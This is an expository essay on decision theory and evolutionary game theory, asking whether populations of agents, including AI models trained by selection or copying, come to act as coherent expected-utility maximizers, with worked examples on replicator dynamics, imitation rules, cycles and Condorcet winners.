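# Do trained AI agent populations converge on coherent preferences?

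## Background: coherent preferences and populations that learn by copying

In decision theory, an agent has coherent preferences when a single numerical scale could account for all its choices. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in the 1940s which conditions the choices have to meet. Their theorem concerns one decision-maker, but many learning systems are populations, such as traders who watch other traders, programs that exchange routines, or AI models that a developer trains in batches, keeping some and discarding the rest. Nobody chooses how such a population behaves as a whole, yet its behaviour changes and may come to look as if it served one consistent set of preferences, though it is not obvious when that should happen.

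The question is difficult partly because agreement and consistency are different properties. Suppose a thousand agents all choose an apple over an orange, an orange over a pear, and a pear over an apple. They agree perfectly, but no ranking of the fruits fits their choices. Now suppose each agent instead carries a fixed table of answers, and someone deletes every agent whose table contains such a cycle. Each survivor's choices fit a ranking, but it only looks up entries in its table, without wanting fruit or ever having compared two pieces of it.

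### The axioms

A prospect is an option that yields each of several consequences with a stated probability, such as a ticket that pays $10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes four axioms about preferences between prospects, given here roughly as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015).

- Completeness: for any two prospects, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone who cannot compare two more people learning to read with two more people reaching the age of sixty, and is not indifferent either, violates it.
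- Transitivity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. Apple over orange and orange over pear must go with apple over pear.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's preferences, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. People who cross a road to pick up a $10 bill accept a minuscule chance of death for a modest gain, so even death has its place in such a mixture.
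- Independence: mixing two prospects with the same third prospect, in the same proportion, does not change which is preferred. If tea beats coffee, a coin flip between tea and water beats a coin flip between coffee and water.

Completeness is the most contested of these axioms when applied to people, because people can find two things incomparable. This matters less for a population of programs. If "preference" just means what the agent picks, and the agent has to pick something, completeness holds automatically. Transitivity and independence can still fail under those conditions.

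In 1953, the French economist Maurice Allais published an example that casts doubt on independence, which otherwise looks harmless. In the example, someone draws one ticket from a drum containing a hundred numbered tickets.

| Prospect | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| L1 | $0 | $2500 | $2400 |
| L2 | $2400 | $2400 | $2400 |
| L3 | $0 | $2500 | $0 |
| L4 | $2400 | $2400 | $0 |

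Many people prefer L2 to L1, because L2 is a sure thing, and L3 to L4, because the risk of getting nothing is large in both. The last column is the same within each pair, so independence requires the agent to ignore it. Without that column, L1 is identical to L3 and L2 to L4. Let u be the value that the agent puts on each sum. Once the shared 66 tickets drop out, preferring L2 to L1 means that 0.34u($2400) is greater than 0.33u($2500) + 0.01u($0). Preferring L3 to L4 means the reverse, so no choice of u satisfies both. These preferences violate independence but nothing else on the list, and they are not circular.

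### What the theorem establishes

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences over all probability mixtures of a finite set of consequences, called prospects, satisfy the four axioms if and only if some utility function u assigns a number to each consequence so that the agent ranks prospects by expected utility. A prospect's expected utility is the sum of each consequence's utility times its probability. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) verified the proof in Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical arguments line by line.

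The utilities come from the preferences. In the Stanford entry's example, a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Set u(Amsterdam) = 0 and u(Cardiff) = 1, and u(Bangkok) has to be 3/4. Set the endpoints at 1 and 5 and it has to be 4. Either scale will do, since only the relative distances carry information. (This is also why nobody can add up utilities across a population without some further assumption: each agent's scale has its own arbitrary zero and unit.)

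Saying that the traveller is indifferent because Bangkok has utility 3/4 therefore explains nothing, since the number only restates the indifference. Expected utility theory cannot describe an agent's reasons for its preferences, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* acknowledges, and it does not describe how those preferences formed either. Economists have mostly accepted this. Jacobs (2016), in *Accounting for Changing Tastes*, quotes Milton Friedman's defence of taking wants as fixed, which is that psychologists should study how wants form and economists should trace their consequences. Cubitt and Sugden (1998), in *The Selection of Preferences Through Imitation*, studied how preferences form, using a model in which any preferences the population shows must result from copying.

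### As-if rationality

Behaviour is as-if rational when a preference ordering would predict it, whether or not the agent has or consults one. The fruit-table survivors above are an artificial case. The biologist R. A. Fisher gave a real one in 1930, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) retells. He explained why so many species produce males and females in nearly equal numbers, even those in which most males never mate, such as elephant seals. When females outnumber males, the average male leaves more offspring than the average female, so parents with a tendency to produce sons end up with more grandchildren, and the tendency spreads until the imbalance has gone. A parent who wanted more grandchildren and knew the sex ratio would also favour sons, but elephant seals behave this way without knowing the ratio.

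An as-if description is easy to produce, but it can mislead in at least two ways. First, it covers only observed choices. A utility function that fits choices between ten pairs of options supports a prediction about an eleventh pair only if the process that produced those choices also covers the eleventh, which a lookup table of ten answers does not. Second, the function may change over time. *A Comment on “The Selection of Preferences Through Imitation”* (Alós-Ferrer and Nermuth, 2002) showed that one can describe Cubitt and Sugden's copying agents, after the fact, as pursuing expected payoffs in a suitably constructed game. At any given moment, the fitted utilities satisfy every von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom, but they depend on how many agents are currently taking each action, so the "preferences" change as the population does. There is a single stable ordering only if the population stops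 changing.

### Selection, imitation and individual learning

A rule is whatever determines an agent's choice in a given decision. The population share x_i is the fraction of agents that use rule i, and the population state is the list of all the shares.

At least three processes can change that state. In selection, agents keep their rules, but something removes some agents and multiplies others. A developer who trains ten models and keeps the two with the best scores is selecting. Friedman's claim that markets crowd out the irrational is also a selection argument, and Mailath (1998) noted that the familiar story about competition driving out firms that fail to maximize profits is essentially an evolutionary argument. In imitation, agents stay in the population but adopt the rules of others. In individual learning, an agent adjusts its rule based on its own results, and would do so even without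 peers.

When information is scarce, copying others saves the effort of finding out for oneself. Jacobs describes imitation as a reasonable response to incomplete information, but notes that it can produce herds whose members ignore what they privately know. The members of a herd agree completely, but their preferences can still be inconsistent.

### The replicator equation

The standard tool for tracking shares is the replicator equation:

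dx_i/dt = x_i (payoff_i − average payoff)

The average is weighted by each rule's share of the population. A rule that earns more than this average gains users in proportion to how many it already has, and a rule that earns less loses users.

Let rule A pay 2 and rule B pay 1, and start with half the population on each. If x is A's share, the average payoff is 2x + (1 − x), or 1 + x, and the equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x). Solving it gives:

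| Time | Share using A | Average payoff | A's payoff minus the average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 1.731 | 0.269 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 1.881 | 0.119 |
| 3 | 0.953 | 1.953 | 0.047 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 1.982 | 0.018 |

A's payoff stays at 2, but its growth slows because the average payoff rises toward 2 as A spreads. In a version with separate generations, each rule's next share is its current share times its payoff, divided by the average payoff. From the same start, A's share goes from 1/2 to 2/3, then 4/5, then 8/9, so the ratio of agents on A to agents on B doubles each generation.

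Under this equation, a rule that nobody uses can never spread, because a share of zero stays at zero. If some rule C would have a payoff of 3 but nobody uses it, the population still converges on A. An observer can therefore infer only that the population prefers A among the rules it started with.

Selection leads fairly directly to the replicator equation if payoff stands for the number of offspring. More surprisingly, imitation leads to it too. *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation* (Fontanari, 2024) gives a short derivation. Every agent plays once and receives a payoff. Two agents are then chosen at random, and the first compares its payoff with the second's. If the second did better, the first copies its rule with a probability proportional to the gap; otherwise it keeps its own. A's share, x, can change only when an A-user meets a B-user, which happens at a rate proportional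 to x(1 − x). Some of these meetings move an agent toward A and others toward B, in proportion to the payoff gap. In a very large population, the net change in x is therefore proportional to x(1 − x) times A's average payoff minus B's, which is the replicator equation for two rules, up to a change in the unit of time.

Fontanari points out that the replicator equation no longer follows if the probability of copying is a nonlinear function of the payoff difference. Suppose A always yields 1, while B yields 4 with probability 0.4 and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.6. Agents who copy in proportion to the payoff gap move toward B, which has the higher average. Agents who copy whoever did better, regardless of the size of the gap, move toward A, because A comes out ahead in 60% of meetings. Two populations with the same payoffs and opportunities can therefore end up with opposite habits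 because their members copy differently.

### Success criteria and free copying

A success criterion is a measure, such as fitness, wealth or reward, that comes from outside the agents and determines which behaviour spreads. For Fisher's seals it is the number of grandchildren, and for the developer with ten models it is test scores. Fontanari's agents also have a success criterion, even though nobody removes or promotes them, because their payoffs are written into the model and they copy only agents with higher payoffs.

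Free copying uses no outside criterion of success. Agents meet peers at random, and each adopts a peer's whole rule with a probability that depends only on the two outcomes observed. The outcomes need not be quantities. If one agent got a red hat and the other got a blue one, there is some chance that the first switches to the second's rule, and the model contains no further fact about which hat is better. Cubitt and Sugden write of this setting that "there is no independent concept of preference or utility". If coherent preferences emerged reliably even here, they would be a product of copying itself. If they emerge only under a success criterion, the criterion is probably responsible, and the next question is how much of the coherence was already built into it.

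It helps to ask separately whether any such population settles, whether the result is consistent, and with respect to what.

A population converges when its state comes to rest at a point. Shares can also cycle indefinitely while their average over time settles. This is a weaker property, but it is easy to confuse with convergence in a chart of averages. A population can also converge without behaving sensibly. Some evolutionary models preserve strictly dominated strategies, which do worse than some alternative whatever everyone else does.

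Testing preferences for consistency means checking them against the axioms, which takes more than one choice. The population in the table above settles on A, but it has only two options, and preferences can be intransitive only when there are at least three. Preferences may also change between choices, and Jacobs observes that their stability and rationality can only be tested together. If a population in training picks A over B one week, B over C the next and C over A the week after, its preferences may be intransitive, or they may have been transitive but changed.

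Asking whether preferences are consistent is meaningless without specifying with respect to what. A buyer who compares cars A and B on speed, B and C on safety, and A and C on looks might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This cycle disappears if "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" count as different options. Relabeling like this can make any pattern of choices consistent, so the description of the options has to be fixed before the test. The standard of comparison also has to be fixed beforehand. A population of models might satisfy every axiom with a utility function that has little to do with the reward its developer specified, and a developer who checked only for consistency would not notice.

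## Copying between two options when nothing counts as success

In Cubitt and Sugden's model, a large population plays a game against nature, meaning that what an agent receives depends on its own prospect and chance, not on what other agents do. The number of possible consequences is finite, and agents need not know the probabilities in any prospect or remember earlier rounds.

### A round of copying

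Each round has three steps.

1. Every agent's prospect yields a consequence.
2. An agent, the reviewer, meets a random peer, the comparator, and sees the peer's consequence.
3. The reviewer either keeps its own prospect or takes over the peer's. The probability of switching depends only on the two consequences, and not on which prospects produced them or how many agents use each.

The reviewer gets the peer's prospect, not the peer's consequence. Someone who copies a lottery winner ends up with a lottery ticket.

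A single table of switching probabilities, with an entry for each ordered pair of consequences, therefore describes all the behaviour in the model. Cubitt and Sugden's index of attractiveness, ψ(a,b), is the probability that b's holder switches on meeting a's holder, minus the probability of the reverse switch. For example, if the holder of a blue hat switches with probability 0.5 on meeting the holder of a red hat, and the holder of a red hat switches with probability 0.3 on meeting the holder of a blue one, then ψ(red, blue) = 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The index lies between −1 and 1, and swapping a and b reverses its sign.

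Averaging extends ψ from consequences to prospects. Let prospect p yield consequence j with probability p_j, and let q yield k with probability q_k. If the two agents' draws are independent, a p-user and a q-user hold the pair (j, k) with probability p_j q_k, so

ψ(p,q) = Σ_j Σ_k p_j q_k ψ(j,k)

Now let x be the share of the population that uses p, while everyone else uses q. As in Fontanari's derivation, only meetings between a p-user and a q-user can change x, and each side reviews the other at the rate x(1 − x). The average difference between their switching probabilities is ψ(p,q), so

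dx/dt = x(1 − x) ψ(p,q)

This is the replicator equation for two rules, with ψ in place of the payoff gap. In its solution, the logarithm of x/(1 − x) changes by ψ per unit of time, where one unit is the average time between an agent's reviews. If ψ(p,q) is positive, p takes over from any starting share above zero. If it is negative, q does, and if it is zero, the shares stay where they are, so with only two options the population always converges.

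### Three for certain against a chance of ten

Suppose the sure option pays 3, and the gamble pays 10 with probability 0.4 and otherwise nothing. The gamble has the higher mean, 4 against 3. If agents always copy a peer who got more and never copy one who got less, then ψ(3,0) = 1 and ψ(3,10) = −1, so the average ψ for the sure option against the gamble is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1) = 0.2.

The sure option takes over. As its share x rises from 1% to 99% of the population, the ratio x/(1 − x) grows by a factor of 99², which takes 2 ln(99)/0.2, or about 46 units of time. It reaches half the population after about 23 units. Average income drifts down from nearly 4 to nearly 3 over this period because agents keep copying others who are richer than they are.

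The arithmetic above uses no fact about money, so "copy whoever got more" does not reintroduce a success criterion. If we renamed 0, 3 and 10 as a green, a blue and a red hat and kept the switching probabilities, the same prospect would win in the same 46 units. The model equally allows a table in which agents copy whoever got less.

The equation describes a very large population. In a small one, luck can eliminate an option while it is rare. Whenever the number of sure-option users changes, it goes up with probability 0.6 and down with probability 0.4, so the sure option dies out about two times in three if it starts with one user, but less than 2% of the time if it starts with ten. Schlag (1996), in *Why Imitate, and if so, How?*, proved for a wide class of copying rules that, over any fixed number of rounds, a large enough population stays as close as one likes to the path that such an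 equation predicts.

Schlag also worked out when this rule goes wrong. With a sure payoff of 3 and a gamble between 0 and 10, the population ends up on the sure payoff, despite its lower mean, whenever the gamble's chance of paying nothing is between 0.5 and 0.7. Above 0.5 the gamble loses most comparisons, but its mean falls below 3 only above 0.7. This result doesn't reflect caution, because the same rule leads the population to choose a 60% chance of 10 over a sure 7, although the gamble's mean is only 6. The rule ignores the size of wins and losses, so it doesn't account for how far 10 exceeds 3 in the first case or how far 0 falls below 7 in the second.

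Copying whoever got more can still do well. Schlag showed that it does not lower expected payoffs when every option has the same spread of random noise, so that the options differ only in their means. *Ordinal Imitative Dynamics* (Loginov, 2019) showed that when only two payoffs are possible, it moves the population exactly as copying in proportion to the payoff gap would, except for speed. The problem arises only with at least three distinct payoffs, as in the example. Loginov uses the same numbers in a game between agents, where one strategy gives 10 against its own users and 0 against the others, while the alternative always gives 3. When 40% use the risky strategy, it earns 4 on average but still shrinks, because most of its users have just received 0 and will copy anyone who got 3.

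### The preferences that copying selects

If the same copying agents face many separate choices between two prospects, the record of which prospect takes over each time looks like a set of preferences, with p preferred to q whenever ψ(p,q) is positive. Cubitt and Sugden's two-option result shows that these preferences are of a kind that two theories of human choice had already described.

One of them is skew-symmetric bilinear (SSB) utility theory, which the decision theorist Peter Fishburn developed in the early 1980s. "Skew-symmetric" means swapping the two prospects reverses the sign of the function's value, and "bilinear" means the function is an average over each prospect's consequences. *Totally Convex Preferences for Gambles* calls a function with both properties an SSB functional, and ψ has both by construction. Fishburn's theory keeps continuity, as *SSB utility theory* (1984) explains,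 but drops transitivity and independence. The averaging still preserves a little of independence, since if p and r are each preferred to q, so is every mixture of p and r.

Conversely, free copying can produce any SSB preferences over a finite set of consequences. If ψ is scaled to stay between −1 and 1, and an agent holding b who meets one holding a switches to a with probability (1 + ψ(a,b))/2, the resulting population has exactly those preferences. So if we know only that a population formed its habits by free copying, we can rule out only the patterns of pairwise choice that SSB theory also rules out.

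David Bell, and independently Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, proposed regret theory, in which people choosing between two options anticipate regret or rejoicing over what the other option would have given them. For each state of the world, such as wet or dry weather, they compare what the two options would give them and weight the comparison by the state's probability. A copying agent makes a similar comparison, except that a real peer has the alternative outcome.

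Whether the two theories agree depends on whether the options share states of the world. One example has two crops and three equally likely kinds of weather.

| | Wet | Mild | Dry |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crop X | 0 | 3 | 10 |
| Crop Y | 3 | 10 | 0 |

Suppose farmers copy whoever got more. If they all live in one valley, farmers who grow Y do better than those who grow X in wet and mild years, and worse in dry years. Then ψ(Y,X) = 1/3, and Y spreads from 1% to 99% in about 28 units of time. If the farmers live far apart and have independent weather, X and Y offer the same prospect, a one-third chance each of 0, 3 and 10, and ψ is zero.

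The basic form of SSB theory, like the averaging formula for ψ, treats prospects as independent. *A Nonlinear, Nontransitive and Additive-Probability Model for Decisions Under Uncertainty* (Fishburn and LaValle, 1987) instead applies an SSB function state by state, as regret theory does. Regret theory can also handle independent lotteries if every pair of outcomes is weighted by the product of their probabilities, and its formula is then the same as Cubitt and Sugden's.

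Bikhchandani and Segal (2014), in *Transitive regret over statistically independent lotteries*, object that this last step is psychologically odd. A gambler who loses at roulette may wish she had played craps, but she is unlikely to compare her loss with each roll of dice she never saw. This objection seems right for people who choose alone, but it doesn't apply to copying agents, because they meet somebody holding one particular result.

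### When copying yields expected utility

A population of copiers behaves like an expected-utility maximizer if some function u satisfies ψ(a,b) = u(a) − u(b) for every pair of consequences. Averaging then makes ψ(p,q) equal to p's expected utility minus q's, so the prospect with the higher expected utility always takes over.

Such a function u exists exactly when ψ(a,c) = ψ(a,b) + ψ(b,c) for all a, b and c, so one can check for it without guessing u. If ψ(a,b) = u(a) − u(b), the equation holds because the u(b) terms cancel. Conversely, if the equation holds, choose any consequence z as a zero point and define u(a) as ψ(a,z). Then ψ(a,b) = ψ(a,z) + ψ(z,b) = u(a) − u(b).

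The rule of copying whoever got more fails the test. Under this rule, ψ(10,3) and ψ(3,0) are both 1, so ψ(10,0) would have to be their sum, 2, which is impossible for a difference between two probabilities. The table only ranks the outcomes, while expected utility also depends on how far apart their utilities are.

If agents copy a richer peer with probability proportional to the payoff gap, the population's choice depends on how far apart payoffs are as well as their order. Suppose payoffs range from 0 to 10 and the probability is one tenth of the gap. Then ψ(a,b) = (a − b)/10, so u is money divided by ten, and the population maximizes expected value. In the example, the sure option's index is now 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.7 = −0.1, so the gamble wins. If agents respond instead to gaps between the square roots of payoffs, the population maximizes the expected square root of money, and the sure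 option wins again.

| Copy a richer peer with a probability that | ψ(sure 3, gamble) | Option that takes over | Time from 1% to 99% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| is always 1 | 0.20 | Sure 3 | 46 |
| is proportional to the gap in money | −0.10 | Gamble | 92 |
| is proportional to the gap in square roots | 0.15 | Sure 3 | 62 |

The last two populations satisfy all the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. The population in the top row violates at least one, but an observer who saw only this choice could not distinguish it from the population in the bottom row.

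Schlag reached proportional copying from another starting point. He asked which rules never lower an agent's expected payoff, whatever the options and however many agents currently use each. His main theorem is that under such a rule, agents must switch only by imitating, and for any two options the net switching probability must be a fixed, non-negative multiple of the difference in payoffs. If the probability responds nonlinearly to that difference, there is some set of gambles in which the agents lower their average payoff. But this is a reason to copy proportionally only for someone who already cares about average payoffs. In a population with no success criterion, nothing makes the switching probabilities follow this rule.

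### Transitivity without independence

Cubitt and Sugden state conditions on imitation that transitivity and independence require. One can see from the averaging formula what each axiom demands of ψ. Mix both p and q with a third prospect r, keeping a proportion λ of the original. The index for the two mixtures is

λ² ψ(p,q) + λ(1 − λ) [ψ(p,r) + ψ(r,q)]

Independence requires this expression to have the same sign as ψ(p,q). If ψ adds up along chains, the bracket equals ψ(p,q), so the whole expression is λψ(p,q) and the axiom holds. If the bracket has the opposite sign to ψ(p,q), a small enough λ reverses the preference.

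This happens in the running example. Agents who copy whoever got more prefer the sure 3 to the gamble. If each option is replaced with a coin flip between it and a sure 10, the first becomes an even chance of 3 or 10, and the second becomes a 70% chance of 10 and a 30% chance of nothing. The first now yields more in 30% of meetings and the second in 35%, with ties in the rest, so the population moves to the second, which contains the gamble. In the Allais problem, the part the options share cancels for people who follow independence, but here it cannot cancel because each agent flips its own coin, so one may get the shared 10 while the other does not.

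The population is still transitive as long as 0, 3 and 10 are the only consequences. Write P(3) and P(10) for a prospect's probabilities of those payoffs, and give it the score

(P(3) + P(10)) / (1 + P(3))

The sure 3 scores 0.5 and the gamble scores 0.4. After the coin flips, they score 0.67 and 0.70, respectively. For any two prospects over these payoffs, the one with the higher score takes over, and preferences that follow a single score cannot form a cycle.

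The general form behind this example is ψ(a,b) = u(a)w(b) − u(b)w(a), where w gives every consequence a positive weight. Averaging preserves the form, and dividing by w(p)w(q) shows that p beats q exactly when u(p)/w(p) is greater than u(q)/w(q), which guarantees transitivity. The form reduces to expected utility when all the weights are equal, so it is a weaker condition than requiring ψ to add up along chains. It is stronger than requiring a sensible ranking of the consequences. For example, copying whoever got more always ranks sums of money correctly, but it can produce cycles among gambles when there are four or more different payoffs. Bikhchandani and Segal (2014) showed that when outcomes are independent and regret is averaged, transitivity requires a mixture of two prospects to rank between them, which is a weakened version of the independence axiom.

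This middle ground disappears when everyone faces the same state of the world. If the valley above also has a crop that pays 10 in wet years, 0 in mild ones and 3 in dry ones, that crop beats Y just as Y beats X, but X beats the new crop. More generally, if any three consequences a, b and c are rotated through three equally likely states, each prospect's index against the next is one third of ψ(a,b) + ψ(b,c) + ψ(c,a). Unless that sum is zero, the three prospects form a cycle. If it is zero for every triple, ψ(a,c) always equals ψ(a,b) + ψ(b,c), and the population maximizes expected utility. So when states are shared, transitivity alone is enough for expected utility. *Decision Analysis under States-Additive SSB Preferences* (1987) also contains this result.

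Bikhchandani and Segal (2011), in *Transitive regret*, argued that this holds for every regret-based preference, including those that combine regrets without averaging them. Chang and Liu (2024), in *Counterexamples to "Transitive Regret"*, dispute a step in that argument, the claim that transitive and continuous regret preferences must treat prospects with the same probabilities as equally good. The rotation argument does not use that step, so the conclusion still holds for copying, where regrets are averaged.

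### Whether ψ is already a preference

An obvious objection is that the agents had preferences from the start. On this view, agents that tend to copy people who hold red hats must like red hats, and ψ is a utility function under another name.

Cubitt and Sugden reply that imitation is the primitive notion in their model, so the switching probabilities do not represent a prior preference. The distinction matters because ψ can differ a good deal from anything an individual agent does. Schlag describes a rule under which agents look only at their own payoff. On a scale from 0 to 10, an agent with 3 switches with probability 0.7, whatever the peer got, and an agent with 0 always switches. An agent with 3 who meets one with 0 will therefore usually switch to the other's prospect, which would not ordinarily be called a preference for 3. Yet ψ(3,0) is 1 − 0.7 = 0.3, the same as under proportional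 copying, and the population maximizes expected value. Conversely, ψ is zero for every pair both when agents always switch and when they never switch.

The switching probabilities might also reflect what is easy to notice. If people talk about their lottery wins but not their losses, buying tickets can spread among people who would be happier without them.

The objection is still partly right, because the model starts with a fixed table that already compares every pair of consequences, and it does not explain where the table came from. It does explain how these comparisons lead to choices between gambles. Agents meet at random, so each pair of outcomes counts in proportion to how often it occurs, without any agent having to calculate anything. But the property that makes the choices coherent, that ψ adds up along chains, must already be in the table. Alós-Ferrer and Nermuth's reading of the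 agents as pursuing payoffs also takes the table as given, so it does not remove that requirement. Copying by itself therefore gives no reason to expect a population to acquire this property if its table lacks it.

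## Copying among three or more options: agreement, cycles and averages

With only two options, a copying population always comes to rest. With three it may not. Consider three prospects, each of which pays one of three amounts with equal chance:

| Prospect | Possible payoffs | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 2, 4, 9 | 5 |
| B | 1, 6, 8 | 5 |
| C | 3, 5, 7 | 5 |

Suppose agents copy whoever got more. When an A-user meets a B-user, nine pairs of payoffs are equally likely. The A-user has more in the three pairs where A pays 9, and also when 2 or 4 meets 1, which makes five pairs out of nine. The same count gives B five wins out of nine against C, and C five out of nine against A. Each of these indices of attractiveness is therefore 5/9 − 4/9 = 1/9, and the pairwise preferences form a cycle. (Agents who copy in proportion to the payoff gap have no such cycle. The three means are equal, so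 every index is zero and the shares never move.)

Any two of these prospects on their own would produce a clear winner. To find out what happens when all three are in use, we need the copying equation for more than two options.

### The copying equation as a zero-sum game

Users of option i gain from users of option j at the rate x_i x_j ψ(i,j), as they did with two options. Adding up over all the rivals gives

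dx_i/dt = x_i Σ_j x_j ψ(i,j)

The sum is option i's index against a randomly chosen member of the population. If we call it i's payoff, the copying equation is the replicator equation without the average payoff, which is always zero here because whatever A gains from B, B loses to A. Alós-Ferrer and Nermuth therefore pointed out that the copying equation is identical to the replicator equation for the game with these payoffs. Cubitt and Sugden had called it only an analogue.

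In this game, two players each name a prospect, and the player who names p receives ψ(p,q) from the player who names q. The game is symmetric because both players have the same choices, and zero-sum because one player's gain is the other's loss. When the prospects are A, B and C, the game is rock-paper-scissors with a stake of 1/9. *The Attractor of the Replicator Dynamic in Zero-Sum Games* (2023) uses the same shortened equation for all symmetric zero-sum games.

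A Fishburn solution is a population state against which no available option has a positive index. It is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game, where neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. Voting theorists call the same mixture a maximal lottery, and use the fraction of voters who prefer one option to another in place of the probability of winning a meeting. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig (2015) list its basic properties in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice*. Von Neumann's minimax theorem guarantees that a maximal lottery exists, and it is almost always unique. It puts all its weight on one option exactly when that option is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in pairwise comparison. A, B and C have no Condorcet winner, and their maximal lottery is one third of each.

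A population may not reach a Fishburn solution even when one exists. Cubitt and Sugden (1998) found that the population tends in the long run to choose options that are maximally preferred in the SSB sense, but that copying may not converge if there is no such option.

### Loops and one-way flows

Writing a, b and c for the three shares, the copying equation becomes

da/dt = a(b − c)/9, db/dt = b(c − a)/9, dc/dt = c(a − b)/9

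The growth rates (b − c)/9, (c − a)/9 and (a − b)/9 add up to zero, so the product of the shares, abc, stays constant. A population that starts with 50% on A and 25% on each of the others has a product of about 0.031. Equal shares would give a product of 1/27, or about 0.037, so this population can never reach them. Its shares follow a closed loop, each swinging between 19% and 50%. While A is common, C spreads because it beats A. B then spreads because it beats C, and then A spreads again. A small loop around the equal mix takes about 98 units of time.

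Alós-Ferrer and Nermuth used known results about zero-sum games to show that every copying process of this kind behaves in one of two ways. In the first, some mixture of all the options gives every option an index of zero, and the population circles such mixtures forever. If it starts near one of these mixtures, it stays near it without getting closer. With more than three options, the paths need not be closed loops and can be extremely complicated.

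It's hard to interpret such a mixture as what the population wants. If agents copied whoever got less, every index would change sign and the population would follow the same loops in reverse around the same rest point. The equal mix of A, B and C is therefore both the best and the worst mixture according to the population's pairwise preferences. Alós-Ferrer and Nermuth agree with Cubitt and Sugden that copying produces nothing here that one could meaningfully interpret as preferences.

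If no mixture of all the options balances in this way, the population moves away from the worst options and toward the best. Suppose a fourth prospect always pays 2.5. It loses to A and B in two meetings out of three and to C every time, so it dies out. A prospect that always pays 4.5 beats A in two meetings out of three but loses to B and to C at the same rate, so it also dies out. Its index against an equal mix of A, B and C is (1/3 − 1/3 − 1/3)/3 = −1/9. It gains users while A is common, but loses more than that during the rest of the loop.

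In both examples the population ends up circling among A, B and C again, so a flow toward the best options doesn't guarantee that the population settles. It does settle if the flow leads to a single option, such as a prospect that always pays 9, which ties with A when A pays 9 and wins every other meeting. The cycle among A, B and C therefore depends on which other options are available. Alós-Ferrer and Nermuth interpret this as a pressure to introduce new prospects, which they think could enter through mutation or experimentation.

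Circling also occurs with learning methods other than copying. According to *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025), a broad class of no-regret learning methods is recurrent in symmetric zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every option, meaning the population keeps returning arbitrarily close to where it started. A no-regret method's long-run average result is about as good as that of the best fixed choice.

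### Whether blind copiers maximize anything

Alós-Ferrer and Nermuth interpret the copiers as if each option's utility were its index against the current population. Agents who copied better-performing options in proportion to the gap in this utility would change the population exactly as Cubitt and Sugden's agents do.

Here are the utilities at three points on the loop described above, in the order in which the population reaches them.

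| Shares of A, B, C | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C | Ranking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50%, 25%, 25% | 0 | −1/36 | 1/36 | C, A, B |
| 25%, 25%, 50% | −1/36 | 1/36 | 0 | B, C, A |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 1/36 | 0 | −1/36 | A, B, C |

Someone who tested the population at any of these points would find a coherent maximizer, but its goals would be different each time. Each ranking also contradicts one of the pairwise results. The first ranks C above B, for example, though B beats C whenever only those two are available.

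Even if the population converges, the resulting stable order may contain little information. At the equal mix of A, B and C, every option has a utility of zero, so the stable preference is complete indifference. If a sure 9 has taken over, A has a utility of −2/3, while B and C both have −1. The fitted preferences are then indifferent between B and C, because they reflect only how each option would do against the sure 9.

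This kind of description also fits too many processes, which is another reason for caution. *On Zero-sum Game Representation for Replicator Dynamics* (2025) shows that if payoffs may depend on the population state, every polynomial replicator dynamic can be written as a zero-sum game, including some that steadily climb toward a maximum. A shifting utility can therefore be fitted both to a population that circles forever and to one that is improving something. Alós-Ferrer and Nermuth offered their interpretation with an apology to Cubitt and Sugden, and no longer mentioned it in the abstract of the version they published in 2003.

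### Why averages settle when shares do not

The growth rate of a share is also the rate at which its logarithm changes, so the copying equation says that ln x_i changes at a rate equal to i's index against the current population. Averaging over a period of length T gives

(ln x_i(T) − ln x_i(0)) / T = i's index against the average population

No share exceeds 1, so ln x_i(T) is never positive, and the left side is at most −ln x_i(0)/T. This bound shrinks to zero as T grows. So in the long run no option has a positive index against the time average, which makes the time average a Fishburn solution by definition. *On algorithmically boosting fixed-point computations* (2023) proves the result for all symmetric zero-sum games.

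Whichever loop the population is on, the agents therefore choose A, B and C a third of the time each over a long period. An observer who pools those choices might wrongly conclude that the agents are indifferent among the three.

### Copying whole rules in rounds

So far, agents have revised one at a time in a continuous flow. In *Context-based Imitation and the Evolution of Behavioral Rules*, Urbano and Wang (2023) studied copying in rounds, among agents who face several kinds of problem, called contexts. In every round, each agent draws a context at random, applies its rule, and looks at a random peer who drew the same context. If the peer did better, the agent copies the peer's whole rule with a fixed probability σ. A rule copied for its results in one context, such as good years, therefore also governs the agent's behaviour in other contexts, such as bad years.

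Each context has its own success criterion, but nothing in the model compares results across contexts. What matters for two rules is how often each does better:

W_ij = σ × (frequency of contexts where i does better − frequency of contexts where j does better)

W replaces ψ, and the next share of rule i is x_i (1 + Σ_j W_ij x_j). In effect, W_ij is the result of a vote between rules i and j in which each context is weighted by its frequency.

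Urbano and Wang's main theorem is that the population reaches consensus on a rule if and only if that rule is a Condorcet winner. A Condorcet winner beats every other rule, so it gains users in each round. Conversely, suppose nearly everyone uses rule i but rule j beats it. The j-users then meet almost only i-users, so j gains on i in every round, and the population cannot settle on i.

With two contexts of unequal frequency, the rule that does best in the more common context is normally a Condorcet winner. With more contexts, a Condorcet winner exists if the contexts can be ordered, say from the worst years to the best, so that for any two rules, one does better below some cutoff and the other does better above it. By the median-voter theorem, with contexts as voters, the winner is then the rule that does best in the median context, which has less than half of the total frequency on each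 side. This rule beats any rival in the median context and in every context on the side away from the cutoff, and together these contexts make up more than half of the total frequency.

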